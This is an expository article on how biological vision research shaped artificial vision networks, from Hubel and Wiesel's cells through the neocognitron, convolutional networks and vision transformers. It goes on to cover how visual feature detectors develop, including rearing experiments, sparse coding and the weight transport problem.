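A network can also predict V1 responses without learning its filters from neural recordings. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) trained a network on videos one layer at a time, then used regression to relate its activity to recorded neurons. When its pooling regions grew in step with the receptive fields at each stage, the network came close to its best performance in V1, V2 (the next visual area) and V4 with a single set of training videos. The V1 test used 102 neurons and 450 images of textures and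 matched noise, so it was narrower than a test on natural scenes.

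## From the neocognitron to convolutional networks

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for recognising shapes into a working simulation. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network that alternates layers modelled on simple cells with layers modelled on complex cells. The network learned to recognise digits wherever they appeared in its input. In 1989 a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories kept this layout but used a different training method. The result, the convolutional network, became the standard design for computer vision in the 2010s.

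### The neocognitron, layer by layer

The neocognitron has three stages, each with a layer of S-cells followed by a layer of C-cells. S-cells match local patterns, as simple cells do. C-cells pool the outputs of S-cells at neighbouring positions, as complex cells do. Every layer contains 24 planes, and all the S-cells in one plane respond to the same pattern, each at its own position.

| Layer | Cells in each plane | What each cell receives |
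|---|---|---|
| Input | 16 × 16 | Light at one point |
| S1 | 16 × 16 | A 5 × 5 patch of the input |
| C1 | 10 × 10 | A 5 × 5 patch of one S1 plane |
| S2 | 8 × 8 | A 5 × 5 patch of all 24 C1 planes |
| C2 | 6 × 6 | A 5 × 5 patch of one S2 plane |
| S3 | 2 × 2 | A 5 × 5 patch of all 24 C2 planes |
| C3 | 1 | All four cells of one S3 plane |

The grids become coarser from stage to stage, so a patch of the same size covers more of the image. Each C3 cell's receptive field is the whole image.

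An S-cell's output is

u = r φ[(1 + Σ a_i x_i) / (1 + (2r / (1 + r)) b v) − 1]

v = √(Σ c_i x_i²)

The x_i are the inputs and the a_i are their excitatory weights. An inhibitory cell computes v, the overall activity in the patch, using fixed weights c_i that are largest in the middle. The weight b sets the strength of this inhibition, r sets how selective the cell is, and φ replaces negative values with zero.

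The formula is easier to follow for a cell that has learned a single pattern. Learning makes each a_i proportional to c_i times the pattern's value at that point, and b proportional to half the pattern's v. Once the weights are so large that the ones in the fraction hardly matter, the formula reduces to

u = φ[(1 + r)s − r]

where s is the match between the input and the learned pattern. The match is 1 if the two have the same proportions and 0 if they have no lit points in common. The cell responds only when s exceeds r / (1 + r). Fukushima set r to 4 in the first stage and 1.5 in the later ones, which gives thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6.

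The next table shows this for a cell that has learned a vertical bar of three points in a 3 × 3 patch, with all the c_i equal.

| Input | Match s | Output if r = 4 | Output if r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned bar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same bar, twice as bright | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The bar plus one extra point | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| The bar with one point missing | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| All nine points | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
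| A horizontal bar | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The extra point lowers the output because it raises v without adding to the excitation. Inhibition therefore lets the cell reject a patch that contains the right pattern along with too much else. It also makes the response nearly independent of brightness, much like the divisive normalisation that Heeger later proposed for V1.

C-cells have fixed weights and an output that levels off as their input grows. If we ignore inhibition, a total input of 1 gives an output of 0.67 and a total input of 2 gives 0.80, so a second active S-cell adds little. A C-cell therefore responds strongly whenever at least one S-cell in its patch does, and moving the pattern by a point or two barely changes the cell's response.

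Fukushima uses the letter A to explain how the stages work together. Different S1 planes detect the peak at the top and the two places where the crossbar meets the sides. An S2 cell responds only if all three features are present in roughly the right arrangement. C1 cells pool over small shifts, so the network still recognises a distorted A in which each feature has moved a little independently of the others. A single template for the whole letter would tolerate far less distortion.

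### Learning without a teacher

The network learns from repeated exposure to patterns, with no labels. At each presentation, it compares the S-cells that have receptive fields in nearly the same place and picks the one with the largest output. If this produces several winners in one plane, only the strongest counts. The winner's weights then change by

Δa_i = q c_i x_i

Δb = q v / 2

where q sets the speed of learning. Every other S-cell in the plane receives the same changes, so the whole plane comes to detect the winner's pattern. Planes without a winner do not change. This competition makes different planes specialise in different features.

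The S-cells did not start as blank slates, since Fukushima gave each plane weak initial weights with a slight preference for one orientation.

In the main test, Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 at random positions, 20 times each. Afterwards, each digit activated a single C3 cell, and no C3 cell responded to more than one digit. Shifting a digit did not change the response, and the network also recognised digits that he had stretched, shrunk, broken or covered with noise. A second network learned to distinguish X, Y, T and Z, which have many strokes in common.

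Ten digits were much harder, and the network could learn them only if Fukushima carefully chose its parameters and the order of presentation. He suspected that 24 planes were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory for more. The tests showed that the design could combine selectivity with tolerance to shifts, but he gave no error rate on unfamiliar handwriting, so it remained unclear how well the network would read real documents.

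### Where Fukushima followed the brain and where he guessed

Biology guided the neocognitron's design. In an interview for Asian Scientist's *The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight* (2021), Fukushima recalled being more interested in how animals' brains process information than in machine learning. His 1980 paper matches each layer to a type of cell. S1 and C1 correspond to simple and complex cells, and S2 and C2 to "hypercomplex" cells, which Hubel and Wiesel had described as responding to more complicated features such as the ends of lines.

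The third stage went beyond their evidence, and Fukushima based it on reports that some neurons in the monkey's inferior temporal cortex respond to triangles, squares or the silhouette of a hand, almost regardless of position and size. He knew that the hierarchy was not entirely correct, because some complex cells receive signals directly from the geniculate nucleus. He still treated the hierarchy as the main route through the visual system and called his network a working hypothesis.

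The rule that all cells in a plane change together had the least support. Fukushima wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses behave this way, or how they could. He based his argument on the regrowth of connections between the eye and the optic tectum. When a fish or amphibian loses half its tectum, the whole retina forms a compressed but orderly map on the remaining half. Like the regrowth that Lettvin and colleagues saw in frogs, this shows that axons can find suitable targets, but not that cells in different places copy one another's weights.

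### The same layout, trained end to end

The neocognitron's learning rule strengthens features that appear often, whether or not they help to distinguish the digits. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, used labels to choose features that do help. They acknowledged that their layout resembled the neocognitron's, but said they preferred backpropagation because it seemed better suited to classification.

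Backpropagation starts from the error E, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. It applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would change E. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

w ← w − η ∂E/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. If many units use the same weight, the derivative is the sum of the contributions from all of them. One error at the output can therefore adjust every filter in the network, including those in the first layer, whereas each S-cell plane learned only from local activity.

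The method had sources besides the neocognitron. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation in 1986 and described shared weights in the same work. In 1987 Alex Waibel combined the two in a speech recognition network that shared its weights across time.

The Bell Laboratories network had four filters in its first layer and twelve in its third, each covering 5 × 5 patches. The second and fourth layers averaged the results over 2 × 2 blocks, and ten output units represented the digits. The team trained it on 2,549 printed digits and 7,291 handwritten ones from envelopes handled by the post office in Buffalo, New York. Thirty passes through these examples took about three days.

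The network misclassified 3.4 per cent of 2,707 new digits. All the errors were on handwritten digits, for which the error rate was about 4.6 per cent. The team could reduce this to 1 per cent by rejecting the least certain 9 per cent of handwritten digits, but that figure is somewhat optimistic because the team chose the rejection thresholds using the test digits. Postal contractors had already separated the digits, and the team had scaled them to a standard size, but the test was still much more demanding than Fukushima's because it used real handwriting by many people and digits that were not in the training set.

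### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

A convolution applies one filter at every position of an image. For an input x, a filter w and a bias b, the result at row i and column j is

y(i, j) = b + Σ_p Σ_q w(p, q) x(i + p, j + q)

where p and q run over the rows and columns of the filter. (Mathematicians usually flip the filter before applying it, which makes no difference when the network learns the weights.) The grid of results, after a nonlinear function, is a feature map. It corresponds to one of Fukushima's S-planes. If the input has several maps, such as the red, green and blue parts of a photograph, the filter has separate weights for each and adds the results together.

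In weight sharing, all units in a feature map use the same weights w and bias b. As a result, shifting the input shifts the feature map by the same amount but otherwise leaves it unchanged, except at the borders. The map still records where each pattern is, so convolution alone does not produce invariance to shifts.

Pooling replaces each small block of a feature map with one number. Average pooling takes the mean of the block, and max pooling takes the largest value. The following example uses a row of eight points and the filter [−1, 2, −1], which has six possible positions. It replaces negative results with zero and then takes the larger value from each pair.

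| Position of bright point | Feature map | After max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 2 |

Moving the point from 4 to 5 does not change the pooled output, but moving it to 6 does, because position 6 is in the next block. One pooling layer therefore gives only limited invariance, and a network needs several to tolerate larger shifts.

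Weight sharing greatly reduces how much a network has to learn. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described LeNet-5, a larger digit reader with a 32 × 32-pixel input. Its first layer has six feature maps of 28 × 28 units, 4,704 in total, and each unit has 25 weights and a bias.

| Design of the first layer | Calculation | Values to learn |
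|---|---|---|
| Every unit receives the whole image | 4,704 × (1,024 + 1) | 4,821,600 |
| Every unit receives a 5 × 5 patch, with its own weights | 4,704 × (25 + 1) | 122,304 |
| Units in a map share their weights | 6 × (25 + 1) | 156 |

Restricting each unit to a small patch reduces the number of values to learn by a factor of about 40, and sharing those values between units reduces it by a further factor of 784. A network without sharing could still learn to detect a stroke in every position, but it would need examples of the stroke in each one. For a limited set of images, having fewer values to learn usually also narrows the gap between the error on training examples and the error on new ones.

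A network's layout can contribute a great deal even without learned filters. LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010), in *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, tested two-stage networks on photographs of 101 kinds of object. With random filters and a trained classifier at the end, one design identified 62.9 per cent of the images correctly. Training the filters as well raised this only to between 64.7 and 65.5 per cent. Random filters worked this well only when the network removed the sign of each filter's output and normalised the results locally, and without those two steps they reached 8.8 per cent. With only about 30 training images of each kind of object, learned filters were unlikely to show a larger advantage.

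### HMAX, a model of the monkey's visual system

While engineers used backpropagation to improve accuracy, some neuroscientists kept the alternating layers as a model of the brain. The best-known example is HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999. According to Maxlab, Riesenhuber's laboratory, the psychologist Mike Tarr named the model, and HMAX is short for "Hierarchical Model and X". Riesenhuber and Poggio designed it to explain recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to recognise objects shaped like bent paperclips. Some neurons preferred one view of one paperclip and kept responding when its size or position changed, although the monkeys had seen it at only one size and position during training.

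The first layer of HMAX contains edge filters at four orientations and twelve sizes. The second layer pools over position and size, the third combines edges into pairs, and the fourth pools again. Each unit at the top has a stored pattern of activity for one view of one object. Only the connections to these units depend on the objects shown, and the modellers fixed all the earlier ones by hand.

Pooling units in HMAX take the maximum of their inputs instead of the sum, because a sum can be larger for several weak matches than for one clear match. Suppose a pooling unit, or C-cell, receives signals from four edge detectors. A clear edge in one place produces 0.9, 0, 0 and 0, while a jumble of weak matches produces 0.3 from each detector. The sum is larger for the jumble, 1.2 against 0.9, but the maximum is three times larger for the edge. A sum also grows when a larger object activates more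 detectors, so it cannot easily keep the same response across sizes.

The researchers tested 21 model units, each tuned to a different paperclip, and counted a unit as invariant as long as it responded more strongly to its preferred object than to any of 60 others. On average, the units tolerated size changes over 2.1 octaves, a little more than a fourfold range, and shifts over 4.6 degrees, compared with about 2 octaves and 4 degrees for the monkeys' neurons. For rotation in depth, the averages were 31 degrees in the model and 42 in the monkeys, which had seen the objects rocking back and forth during training.

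These similarities show that alternating filters and max pooling can produce invariance from a single view without feedback, but not that cortex computes a maximum. When two objects appear together, an inferior temporal neuron often responds about as strongly as it does to the more effective object alone, as expected from a maximum. However, the model's designers had no direct evidence of a circuit that computes a maximum, and they listed several that could approximate it.

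### AlexNet

Convolutional networks were already in commercial use when HMAX appeared. LeCun and colleagues report that by the late 1990s a system built around them was reading more than 10 per cent of cheques in the United States. But for recognising everyday objects in photographs, most researchers still preferred hand-designed features, partly because they had too few labelled images and too little computing power to train large networks.

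By 2012, the ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, and graphics processors had made training much faster. Dan Cireşan and colleagues had already used these processors to win smaller contests with convolutional networks. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton then trained the network now known as AlexNet, described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It has five convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and about 60 million weights. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

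In the 2012 contest, an entry could make five guesses for each image. The AlexNet team's entry, which averaged the predictions of seven networks, had no correct guess for 15.3 per cent of images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry. Within about two years, nearly all the leading entries were convolutional networks.

AlexNet followed LeNet's general plan with several changes. It used max pooling over overlapping blocks. Its units replaced negative totals with zero, as Fukushima's S-cells had done, which made training several times faster than with the smooth functions common at the time. AlexNet also divided each unit's activity by that of neighbouring feature maps, which the team compared to inhibition between real neurons. This step reduced the error by a little over one percentage point.

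Depth mattered more, since removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised the error on the first guess by about two percentage points. Yet the convolutional layers contain only about 2.3 million of the network's 60 million weights. The rest are in the last three layers, where each unit receives signals from every unit in the preceding layer and no weights are shared.

### What engineers borrowed

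The alternation of selective and pooling layers in convolutional networks comes from the simple-complex scheme. LeCun and colleagues trace it to Hubel and Wiesel, by way of the neocognitron, in their 1998 paper. The idea of repeating this pair of layers to build a hierarchy has the same origin, but Hubel and Wiesel's recordings supported only the first steps, and Fukushima extrapolated the rest.

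The origin of local receptive fields is less certain. LeCun and colleagues trace them to both the perceptron of the early 1960s and studies of the cat's visual system, which appeared at almost the same time. An engineer could also have chosen them from the properties of images alone, since neighbouring points are much more strongly related than distant ones.

Exact weight sharing has no known biological equivalent. V1 contains similar detectors at many positions, but each neuron has its own synapses, and the cortex devotes far more neurons to the centre of gaze than to the edges of the visual field. Backpropagation came from calculus, with early versions in control theory, and researchers dispute whether the brain could do anything similar. Animals also learn to see without a million photographs labelled by category.

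In these papers, biology's influence fades as the networks improve. Fukushima named a cell type for almost every layer. The 1989 postal-code paper cites Fukushima but not Hubel and Wiesel, and it justifies local filters and shared weights by the need to keep the number of adjustable values small. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), which presents a closely related network, says the built-in constraints come "from the task domain". The AlexNet paper cites neither Fukushima nor Hubel and Wiesel, and it justifies convolution on the grounds that its assumptions about images are mostly correct. Biology thus had most influence on the original layout, and engineers kept the parts that worked in practice.

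### Vision transformers

If the layout survived only because it worked, a different one could replace it. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer, adapted from networks that process text. It divides an image of 224 × 224 points into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, to which it adds a learned code for the patch's position. Each layer then updates every patch using information from all the others:

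z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

A_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

The lists q, k and v are weighted sums of each patch's current values, and d is the length of q and k. A_ij determines how much patch i takes from patch j. It depends on what the patches contain, whereas the weight between two positions in a convolution is fixed and is zero beyond the edge of the filter. Even the first attention layer can combine opposite corners of the image. The standard design has no pooling between layers, so it keeps all 196 patches to the end.

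The vision transformer gave up most of the built-in locality and the gradual pooling of convolutional networks, but kept their depth and weight sharing. Its first step applies the same weights to every patch, which makes it a convolution with large steps, and each later layer also uses the same weights for all patches.

Dosovitskiy's team found that the advantage of convolutional networks depended on the amount of training data. Transformers trained on the 1.3 million ImageNet photographs did worse than convolutional networks of similar size trained on the same photographs. After training on about 300 million images, their best transformer classified 88.6 per cent of the ImageNet test photographs correctly. A large convolutional network trained on the same images reached 87.5 per cent, and another, trained by a different method, reached about 88.5 per cent.

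Transformers can also close the gap without more images. Hugo Touvron and colleagues raised one vision transformer's accuracy from 77.9 to 83.1 per cent, mainly by training it on cropped, distorted and blended copies of the photographs they already had. A network learns from such copies some of the tolerance that pooling builds in. Transformers can learn locality as well. Maithra Raghu and colleagues found in 2021 that some parts of the early layers drew mainly on nearby patches after training on the large dataset, but not after training on ImageNet alone.

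Convolutional networks have improved too. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues updated an older convolutional design with features and training methods from transformers. The new network matched or slightly exceeded Swin, a leading transformer of the time that had restored local windows and a hierarchy of increasingly coarse grids. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached 90.4 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, similar to vision transformers trained with comparable computing power. Part of the transformers' early advantage therefore came from larger datasets and better training methods rather than from dropping the biologically inspired layout.

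Researchers have also removed more of the locality. In 2024 Duy-Kien Nguyen and colleagues treated each pixel as a separate patch, so the network had no built-in information about which pixels were neighbours. It still learned to classify small images well, but needed much more computation. Labels are no longer essential for either design. Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, is a vision transformer with about seven billion weights that learned general-purpose visual features from 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Meta then used it to train smaller convolutional networks for devices with limited computing power.

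With enough data and computing power, networks without local filters followed by pooling recognize objects about as accurately as networks with them, so accurate recognition does not require this layout. The layout helps when there are fewer training images, because the network does not have to learn from examples that nearby points belong together or that a small shift seldom changes what an object is.

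## How feature detectors are acquired: genes, experience and learning rules

Engineers choose the layout of a convolutional network, and training on examples sets its filters. Animals also inherit a starting structure that experience can change, but how much they depend on experience varies. Toads recognise worms without ever having caught one, while a kitten with one eye closed for its first three months becomes blind in that eye. Physiologists have tried to learn why V1 detects edges rather than other patterns by controlling what young animals see, and modellers have tried by training networks on natural images.

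### Selectivity before visual experience

Monkeys develop orientation selectivity without vision but need vision to keep it. In *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment*, Wiesel (1981) reports that newborn monkeys that have never seen a contour already have V1 neurons that prefer particular orientations. He also describes a monkey whose eyelids were stitched shut over both eyes from birth to four weeks. Its neurons responded briskly and were highly selective, and their preferred angles changed across the cortex in the usual regular sequence. After many months of closure, a considerable fraction of neurons responded weakly or not at all, and many had no preferred orientation.

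Kittens are less mature at birth, and their V1 neurons respond weakly or erratically until they are three or four weeks old. Kittens that cannot see also develop selective neurons, but some of their neurons have no preferred orientation or do not respond at all, so it is less certain that every V1 neuron in a cat can mature without vision.

Neurons' tuning can match the environment even without experience. Horizontal and vertical edges are especially common in natural scenes, and several species devote more cortex to them than to oblique edges. According to *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, this bias shrinks in young ferrets after their eyes open and is stronger in ferrets raised in the dark.

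Before the eyes open, bursts of spikes spread across the retina roughly once a minute, as *On the Role of LGN/V1 Spontaneous Activity as an Innate Learning Pattern* explains. These retinal waves make neighbouring ganglion cells fire together, so neurons further along the visual pathway could use them to sort their inputs by position. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity* reports that selectivity for horizontal motion almost disappeared from the retinas of mutant mice that lack the normal waves of the first week after birth, while raising normal mice without visual experience had little effect. The mechanism is unknown. The waves could have trained the circuit by travelling more often in one direction, but later waves had the same directional bias in mutant and normal mice.

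Waves do not shape every feature detector. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* reports that the same mutation leaves the organisation of orientation selectivity in the retina intact, although it disturbs orientation selectivity in the superior colliculus.

### Closing one eye

Hubel and Wiesel began their deprivation experiments in the early 1960s, partly because children born with cataracts often see poorly even after surgery. They stitched a kitten's eyelid shut, which reduced the light reaching the retina by only a factor of about three but kept the eye from seeing any shapes. When they opened the eye after three months, most V1 neurons responded only to the other eye. The retina and the geniculate neurons still responded normally, so the defect was in the cortex.

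In monkeys, fibres carrying signals from the two eyes end in alternating bands in layer 4 of V1, each about half a millimetre wide. After one eye had been closed, the open eye's bands were wider than normal and the closed eye's had shrunk to narrow strips.

The effect can occur only during a period early in life, which Hubel and Wiesel called the critical period. In monkeys younger than six weeks, closing one eye for a few days is enough to change which eye most neurons prefer. During the second year, the change takes months of closure, and in adults it does not occur. The critical period lasts three to four months in cats and perhaps five to ten years in humans. It also limits recovery. When the researchers opened a monkey's closed eye at three weeks and closed the other one, nearly all the neurons switched to the newly opened eye. Doing the same at one year had no effect.

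After monkeys had both eyes closed for a few weeks, their neurons still responded well, but most now responded to only one eye. This suggests that disuse alone doesn't explain why a closed eye loses its connections when the other eye stays open. Monkeys with a squint, which Hubel and Wiesel produced by cutting an eye muscle, also had very few binocular neurons, although both eyes were open. Wiesel concluded that the inputs compete, and that an input may survive only if it is active while the neuron fires.

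A simple learning rule has this property:

Δw = η y (x − ½)

Here w is the strength of one eye's input, x is 1 when that input is active and 0 otherwise, y is the neuron's firing rate, and η sets the speed of learning. In the example below, the left input has strength 0.6, the right has 0.4, η is 0.1, and y is the total strength of the active inputs.

| Condition | Activity | Change in left | Change in right |
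|---|---|---|---|
| Normal vision | Both together | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Right eye closed | Left only | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Squint | Left alone, then right alone | +0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01 | −0.03 + 0.02 = −0.01 |

With a squint, the stronger input to each neuron slowly takes over. Some neurons start with a stronger left input and others with a stronger right one, so the cortex ends up with one set of neurons that responds to the left eye and another that responds to the right. The same happens with both eyes closed if spontaneous activity in the two eyes is not synchronised. This fits the results in monkeys better than those in kittens, which kept most of their binocular neurons after both eyes were closed.

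### Raising kittens with stripes

Closing one eye changes which eye drives a neuron. To find out whether experience can also change the pattern a neuron detects, Helmut Hirsch and Nico Spinelli raised kittens that saw vertical stripes with one eye and horizontal stripes with the other. They found 21 neurons with elongated receptive fields. *Development of the Brain depends on the Visual Environment* (Blakemore and Cooper, 1970) reports that all 21 responded to only one eye and that 20 preferred the orientation that eye had seen.

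Blakemore and Cooper kept two kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day inside a striped cylinder. One saw only vertical stripes and the other only horizontal ones, for almost 300 hours in total. Afterwards, neither kitten had any V1 neurons that responded to the orientation at right angles to its stripes. Each kitten followed a moving stick held at the familiar angle and ignored it at the other.

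Neurons might have shifted their preferences towards the angle of the stripes, or neurons that preferred other angles might have stopped responding. Blakemore and Cooper favoured the first explanation because they found no unresponsive stretches of cortex.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) reviews studies that found a complete loss of the unseen orientations, a moderate bias or no effect. The studies varied in the kittens' ages, the length of exposure and the method of showing stripes. Sampling was also a problem. Neurons in one column of cortex prefer the same angle, so a few electrode tracks can easily give a biased count.

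Stryker, Sherk and colleagues (1978), in *Physiological consequences for the cat's visual cortex*, sampled neurons at regular intervals in nine cats raised with goggles. A computer measured each neuron's preferred orientation, and the experimenters did not know what each cat had seen. Selective neurons tended to prefer the orientation the cat had seen, but far fewer neurons than normal were selective. The team concluded that experience mainly maintains the selectivity neurons already have, though it could not rule out that some neurons had changed their preferred orientation.

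Wiesel's laboratory obtained a similar result in a monkey that saw vertical stripes through one eye for 57 hours while the other eye was closed. Its neurons still covered all orientations, arranged in the usual order. Those that preferred roughly vertical lines mostly responded only to the open eye, which is the usual effect of closing one eye. Many neurons that preferred roughly horizontal lines, which neither eye had seen, still responded to the closed eye.

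Optical imaging, which measures activity across a whole area of cortex, has since confirmed that more of the cortex comes to respond best to the familiar orientation. Hunt and colleagues cite an increase of roughly 60 per cent in kittens raised in striped surroundings. Goggles worn continuously have a stronger effect. In *Supranormal orientation selectivity of visual neurons in orientation-restricted animals*, 69 per cent of one cat's V1 responded most strongly to angles within 22.5 degrees of the one it had seen, a range that covers 25 per cent of all orientations.

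Tanaka, Tani and colleagues (2009), in *A Postnatal Critical Period for Orientation Plasticity in the Cat Visual Cortex*, imaged the same kitten before and after it wore goggles for a week. Responses to the orientation it saw through the goggles had grown, and responses to the perpendicular orientation had fallen by at least as much. A patch of cortex can therefore change its apparent preference partly because its old response has weakened, so both explanations remain possible.

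Tanaka and colleagues found that goggles had this effect from about two to eight weeks of age. Kittens that first wore them after seven or eight weeks had less cortex than normal for the familiar orientation. The team also infused one side of the brain with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which help strengthen synapses when a neuron and its input are active together. In two young kittens, the drug almost prevented the cortex for the familiar orientation from expanding. It also weakened orientation selectivity overall, so the experiment does not isolate the drug's effect on learning.

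### Sending visual signals to the auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that axons from the retina grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, which then sent visual signals to the auditory cortex. In 2000, the group reported that many neurons in the auditory cortex had become selective for orientation, with tuning about as sharp as in V1. Neurons with similar preferences lay close together, although the map was less orderly than the one in V1. In a separate experiment, ferrets trained to respond differently to lights and sounds gave the response they had learned for lights even when only the rerouted pathway could detect the light.

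Orientation selectivity therefore does not depend on a genetic programme found only in visual cortex. The experiment does not show that the ferrets learned it by looking at edges, because the rerouted axons also carried retinal waves and much of the wiring is similar throughout the cortex. The less orderly map suggests that the auditory cortex kept some of its own inherited structure.

### Sparse coding

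None of this explains why the cortex should detect edges. Barlow proposed in 1961 that sensory neurons remove redundancy from their input, an idea now called efficient coding. For example, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so a separate signal for each one would repeat much information.

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested a related idea. They assumed that any small patch of a natural image is the sum of a few patterns from a large set, and trained a network to find the set by minimising

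E = Σ_p [I(p) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(p)]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ)

I(p) is the brightness of the patch at point p. Each basis function φ_i is a pattern the size of the patch, and the coefficient a_i is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the patch and the sum of the patterns. The second is a penalty that is lower when fewer coefficients are active. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and σ sets the scale of the coefficients.

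One of the penalties they used is S(x) = log(1 + x²). If σ is 1, coefficients of 2 and 0 give a total penalty of log 5, or 1.61. Two coefficients of 1.41 have the same sum of squares but give a total penalty of 2 log 3, or 2.20. The penalty therefore favours concentrating activity in one coefficient.

The network starts with random basis functions and receives 16 × 16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes. Filtering first weakens gradual changes in brightness, much as centre-surround cells do. For each patch, the network holds the basis functions fixed and adjusts the coefficients until they stop changing:

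da_i/dt = b_i − Σ_j C_ij a_j − (λ/σ) S′(a_i / σ)

The value b_i is the weighted sum that φ_i gives when used as a filter on the patch. C_ij measures how much φ_i and φ_j overlap, so similar functions suppress each other. The last term pulls every coefficient towards zero. Suppose two functions, each with C_ii = 1, have an overlap of 0.8, and the patch is identical to the first function. As filters, they give 1 and 0.8. If we ignore the last term, the coefficients settle at 1 and 0, because the first function accounts for the whole patch.

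The network then changes each basis function in proportion to its coefficient and to the part of the patch that remains unexplained:

Δφ_i = η ⟨a_i (I − Î)⟩

Here Î is the reconstructed patch, and the angle brackets stand for an average over 100 patches. An active function therefore gains some of what the reconstruction is missing. The network also rescales the functions so that all coefficients vary by the same amount. Otherwise, it could reduce the penalty by making the functions larger and the coefficients smaller. The functions stopped changing after about 400,000 patches.

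Nearly all of the 192 resulting functions were striped patterns, each at one orientation, confined to a small part of the patch and similar to Gabor functions. A 3 × 3 patch with a vertical bar of brightness 1 helps explain why. If each function covers a single point, the bar needs three coefficients of 1, with a total penalty of 3 log 2, or 2.08. A single bar-shaped function, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1, needs one coefficient of 1.73, with a penalty of log 4, or 1.39. Extended edges are common in natural images, so elongated functions lower the average penalty. Very long ones would match few edges exactly, because edges bend and end, and the network would need other functions to correct the errors.

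Sparseness matters because only removing correlations between pairs of points does not give this result. Principal component analysis, the standard method of this kind, produces patterns that spread across the whole patch. It produces the same patterns from random noise that has the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as natural images, so it does not capture what distinguishes edges from such noise.

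The learned functions matched simple cells well but not exactly. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 for simple cells, and they did not explain direction selectivity or complex cells. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) considers codes with more functions than input dimensions. This is closer to V1, where neurons far outnumber the fibres that bring them visual signals.

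Independent component analysis is a close relative. It looks for a set of filters W whose outputs u = Wx are as statistically independent as possible, by minimising

Σ_i S(u_i) − log |det W|

averaged over many patches x. The second term stops the filters from shrinking to zero or becoming copies of one another. With as many filters as input dimensions and no reconstruction error, this is equivalent to sparse coding with the same S, and it also turns natural images into edge filters.

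Such learning could begin before birth. In 2008, Mark Albert, Adam Schnabel and David Field applied an efficient-coding method to simulated retinal waves instead of photographs and again obtained filters similar to the receptive fields of simple cells. The borders of the waves served as edges. Learning from internally generated activity could explain how an animal has edge detectors before it has any visual experience.

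### The same filters from different objectives

AlexNet learned similar filters with no explicit sparseness penalty. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colour channels. The filters started from random values, and backpropagation adjusted them only to reduce errors in naming the objects in photographs. After training, many were Gabor-like stripes at various angles and widths, and others were coloured blobs.

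Gabor-like filters in a network are therefore weak evidence about how the brain acquires similar ones. If two learning rules both almost always produce such filters, the filters cannot be used to tell which rule produced them. Sparse coding, independent component analysis and image classification have little in common except that they learn from natural images, so the filters probably depend more on the images than on the rule. Evolution could also have produced the same filters without any learning during an animal's life.

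Abnormal rearing should be a stricter test of a model, which has to predict how neurons change when the images change. Hunt and colleagues trained three algorithms on images filtered to imitate six rearing conditions, including stripes, a closed eye and a squint. With normal images, 17 per cent of the units in their main model responded to only one eye. The share rose to 31 per cent when the two eyes saw stripes at right angles to each other, and to 89 per cent when only one eye could see at a time. Real cats show changes in the same direction, which supports the idea that experience adapts receptive fields to the statistics of the input.

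However, all three algorithms reproduced the main results. The one clear difference was that independent component analysis recovered less when a mostly closed eye received a little normal experience. The researchers suggest that this was because it had half as many units. The models predict the outcome of rearing but not its timing. They have no critical period and do not explain why late exposure reduced the territory of the familiar orientation in Tanaka's kittens.

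Hunt and colleagues propose a more distinctive test, which is to raise animals with a display of random points, most of them faint and a few very bright. Their main model predicts that this will produce small, spot-like receptive fields, even if half of the input consists of natural scenes. Ordinary random noise with the same average contrast has much less effect in the model.

### Could the brain use backpropagation?

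If filters cannot identify the learning rule, the biology of synapses might at least rule some out. Backpropagation needs an error signal for every unit. For a unit j in an early layer, this signal is

δ_j = f′(z_j) Σ_k W_kj δ_k

where z_j is the unit's weighted sum, W_kj is the weight from unit j to a later unit k, and δ_k is the later unit's error. A chemical synapse carries spikes in one direction, so the error cannot return through the connection that W_kj describes. A separate feedback connection could carry it, but its strength would have to equal W_kj and stay equal as both changed. This is the weight transport problem, which Stephen Grossberg described in 1987.

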